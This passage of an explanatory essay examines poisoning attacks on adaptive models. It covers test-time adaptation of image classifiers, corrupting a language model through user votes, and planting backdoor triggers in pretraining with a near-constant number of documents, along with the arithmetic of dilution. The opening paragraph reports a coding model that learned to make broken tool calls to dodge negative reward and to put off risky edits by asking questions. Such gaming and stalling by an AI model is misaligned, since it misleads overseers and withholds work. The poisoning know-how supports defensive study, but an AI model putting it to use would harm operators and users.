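Large batches also give the operator time to test each version before release. Testing should catch an attack that makes the model worse in general, but it won't catch one that changes the model only on inputs missing from the tests. Training can produce unwanted behaviour even without an attacker, as it did with Composer. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to run a command or read a file), so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues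 noticed the second problem because the rate of editing was falling, but an attacker would look for a change that doesn't show up in such statistics.

### Attacks on models that adapt to their inputs

Image classifiers that keep adapting to their users' pictures are the modern models most similar to the learner that updates on every point. Adapting helps when blur or noise makes these pictures differ from the training data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* covers two adaptation methods that take one picture at a time and two that take batches. In one of its tests, each picture comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, as in the limited-control model.

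Su and colleagues ran their main tests with half of the stream coming from the attacker, a very large share for one attacker, but also tried smaller shares. The attacker had the model's original weights, but not the current ones or other users' pictures, and could change each pixel by up to 30 per cent of the brightness range. That is a large change, but the pictures were already so corrupted that it was hard to see.

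The table shows the percentage of benign pictures that three adaptation methods misclassified under the more harmful of two attacks. Tent adjusts the network to make its answers more confident. EATA does the same but skips pictures the network is very unsure about, and SAR adds a safeguard against unstable updates.

| Method | No attack | 10% hostile | 20% hostile | 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
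| Tent | about 20 | 39.2 | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| EATA | about 18 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 45.2 |
| SAR | about 19 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 26.8 |

The same network got 43.8 per cent wrong without adaptation. Even Tent was therefore better than not adapting when a tenth of the stream was hostile, but it was much worse when a fifth was. SAR was still better than not adapting when half of the pictures were hostile.

The harm grew with the attacker's share in this test. But a larger share also meant more hostile pictures, so we can't tell from this test whether the share or the number mattered. Bunching the hostile pictures together made little difference. Across seven methods, it raised the average error under the stronger attack from 36.3 to 36.8 per cent, perhaps because an attacker who controls half of the stream has little left to gain from timing.

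Su and colleagues also added defences one at a time to a simple method like Tent, again with half of the stream hostile. The figures below are the errors under whichever attack did more harm:

| Defences in use | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Skipping uncertain pictures | 46.2% |
| Also requiring the same answer on altered copies of a picture | 24.0% |
| Also averaging the model over time | 20.2% |

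At each step, the averaging moves a second copy of the model 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current one, and uses this copy to guide the updates. This is the running-mean rule with a window of 1,000 batches. Su and colleagues call averaging very effective, but they added it after the other two defences had removed most of the harm, so their test is weak evidence about averaging alone. Better evidence comes from CoTTA, a method that averages over time and also resets some weights at random. On the same pictures, the worst attack raised CoTTA's error from 16.5 to 18.3 per cent when the hostile pictures were spread evenly, and from 16.2 to 20.9 per cent when they were bunched together. On a harder dataset, the error rose from 63.0 to 68.8 per cent when they were spread evenly, and from 62.5 to 72.4 per cent when they were bunched.

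### Poisoning through ratings

An attacker who can only rate answers has less control than one who supplies pictures, because the model writes the answers. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), early work corrupted the reward model, which turns human preferences into training rewards, but needed an amount of poisoned data that may be impractical.

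*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what one ordinary user could do to open models with 7 billion parameters. The user could write prompts and vote on the answers, but had no access to the weights or to other people's data. The attack works only if the model already gives the desired answer some of the time but not always, because votes can't reinforce an answer that never appears and add little when the model always gives it.

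In the standard test, the attacker supplied 200 of the model's 2,000 training examples, so ν was 10 per cent. Hillel and colleagues then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. It endorsed a made-up animal 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. The model also chose insecure code over a secure alternative 53 per cent of the time, which shows hardly any preference, since guessing would give 50 per cent.

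False claims were much harder to get into answers that the model wrote freely. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had no effect on these answers, and poisoning 5,000 of 10,000 put false claims in 16 per cent of them. Insecure code, however, appeared in 60 per cent of free answers with only the original 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer a habit it already has than to override what it knows.

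The effect also seems to depend on the training method. These tests used KTO. With another method, DPO, Hillel and colleagues report effects of 11 per cent for choices between two statements and 5 per cent for free answers. These effects look a good deal weaker, although the researchers describe the results as comparable.

Mixing in ordinary feedback gave little protection in the two-statement test. With 10,000 clean examples, or 100 for every poisoned one, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But the clean examples came from a general-purpose dataset, and presumably few concerned the stock market. On a real service, other users might ask about the same news and vote against the false answer.

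Users other than the attacker might also vote badly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes ordinary feedback as a noisy learning signal and shows a real user praising answers that broke the model's safety rules. An operator therefore can't assume that these users' feedback will move the model back towards good behaviour.

### Does the share or the number of attack points decide?

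The strongest evidence for the number comes from models that learn from web text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch in a project by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a response that the model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. Here the response was gibberish. The attacker could choose what the documents said but not where they appeared in the training text.

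The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. In the largest model's training data, about a billion tokens of other text separated one poisoned document from the next on average, but the response still built up.

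Larger models learn more from each example, so their greater sensitivity might have offset the dilution of the poisoned data. Two other results suggest that this isn't the main explanation. When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the clean data for the two smaller models, the attack worked about as well as before. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

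Under the ceiling for the centroid detector, an attacker with a share of 0.00016 per cent could move the detector's centre by less than two millionths of a radius. The detector is harder to poison with so small a share because every benign point pulls on its centre, while very few benign documents, if any, teach the large model how to respond to the trigger.

A learner with a single weight shows how much this matters. Let the weight, w, be its response to some feature of the input, such as a particular phrase. Every attack point contains the feature and has the label 1. A benign point contains it with probability p, and then has the label 0. With the squared loss and a learning rate η, points without the feature leave w unchanged, so on average

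E(w') = w + η[ν(1 − w) − (1−ν)pw]

The two terms in the bracket balance at

w = ν / (ν + (1−ν)p)

which is simply the attacker's share of the points that contain the feature.

| How many benign points contain the feature | w at ν = 1% | w at ν = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

A trigger that nobody else uses belongs in the bottom row. The attacker controls every point that contains it, so how far he can move w depends on the number of points he supplies. With η = 0.05, he needs 59 attack points to bring w to 0.95, whether they arrive consecutively or with a million benign points in between. In the top row, every benign point moves w back, and the attacker can bring w no further than his share of the stream.

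### When benign data wear the response away

A real network uses the same weights for many inputs, so benign data can disturb a planted response even if they never contain the trigger. Suppose that each benign point erases a small fraction δ of the response. For small shares, the response then settles at about

w = νη / (νη + δ)

and the attacker's share matters again. If δ is one in a million and η is 0.05, he needs a share of 0.002 per cent to hold the response at half strength. Below that, benign data erase it faster than he can build it up.

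Souly and colleagues also planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. A constant number of poisoned documents may therefore be enough for a training run that ends, while someone attacking a model that never stops learning would have to keep sending more.

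They also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. If so, a learner that updates on every point would be the easiest target, since each poisoned example gets its own step.

### Which measure to use

Halder and colleagues studied how poisoning lowers a language model's general quality on clean text, whereas backdoors leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. They trained models with randomly placed poison and found that the loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data. The exponent changed with model size and training length, so a measurement on one model may not predict the harm to another.

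In the solvable model, each data point carries information about one feature, chosen at random. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a million points are hostile. If there are also a million features, a typical feature has only about one clean example, so a single hostile point can dominate what the model learns about it. This happens to about one feature in a thousand, and the rest are unharmed. If there are only ten features, each has about 100,000 clean examples and 100 hostile ones, so every feature is harmed, but only slightly. In both cases, the hostile share of the data is a sensible measure of the overall harm, but it doesn't predict the harm to any particular feature, which depends on how many clean examples that feature has.

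An attacker who can choose which feature to poison does much better than one who scatters points at random. With a million points and 1,000 features, each feature has about 1,000 clean examples. Scattering 1,000 poisoned points at random adds about one to each feature, while aiming them all at one feature gives the attacker half of its data. Halder and colleagues do not analyse such targeted attacks or triggers, and their theory applies to large language models only under certain assumptions, which they do not show to hold.

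The attacker's share of the data is a better guide than the number of poisoned points to attacks on behavior that most users' data affect, such as a chatbot's tone or a classifier's accuracy on common pictures. For attacks on rare inputs, the number is the better guide. A service with enough traffic to make the attacker's share negligible is therefore well protected against attacks on common behavior, but may have almost no protection against attacks on rare inputs.

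### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures what share of the data real attackers obtain. The closest figure is an estimate by Carlini and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. The Dolma share is roughly 1,700 times the share that planted the backdoor in the largest model. Against a centroid detector, it would give a ceiling of only 0.0027 radii. There is no comparable estimate for user feedback, which would depend on how many accounts one person can run and how many of their votes the company discards.

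It is also unclear whether a constant number of votes would be enough on a large service. If 250 were enough, they would be about 0.001 per cent of the requests in one Tab cycle. Hillel and colleagues tested dilution only to about 1 per cent, on models much smaller than the leading ones. Their failures with free answers suggest that the number needed varies a lot with the attacker's goal. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

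The biggest gap is that Hillel and colleagues trained on each set of feedback only once. Their training method also penalised differences between the new model and a reference copy of the original. A company that retrains every few hours might use its latest version as the next reference. The reference would then move with the model, much as the acceptance ball follows the centre of the detector, and small shifts could add up over many cycles. Testing this would require running a model through dozens of cycles with a few hostile users in each.
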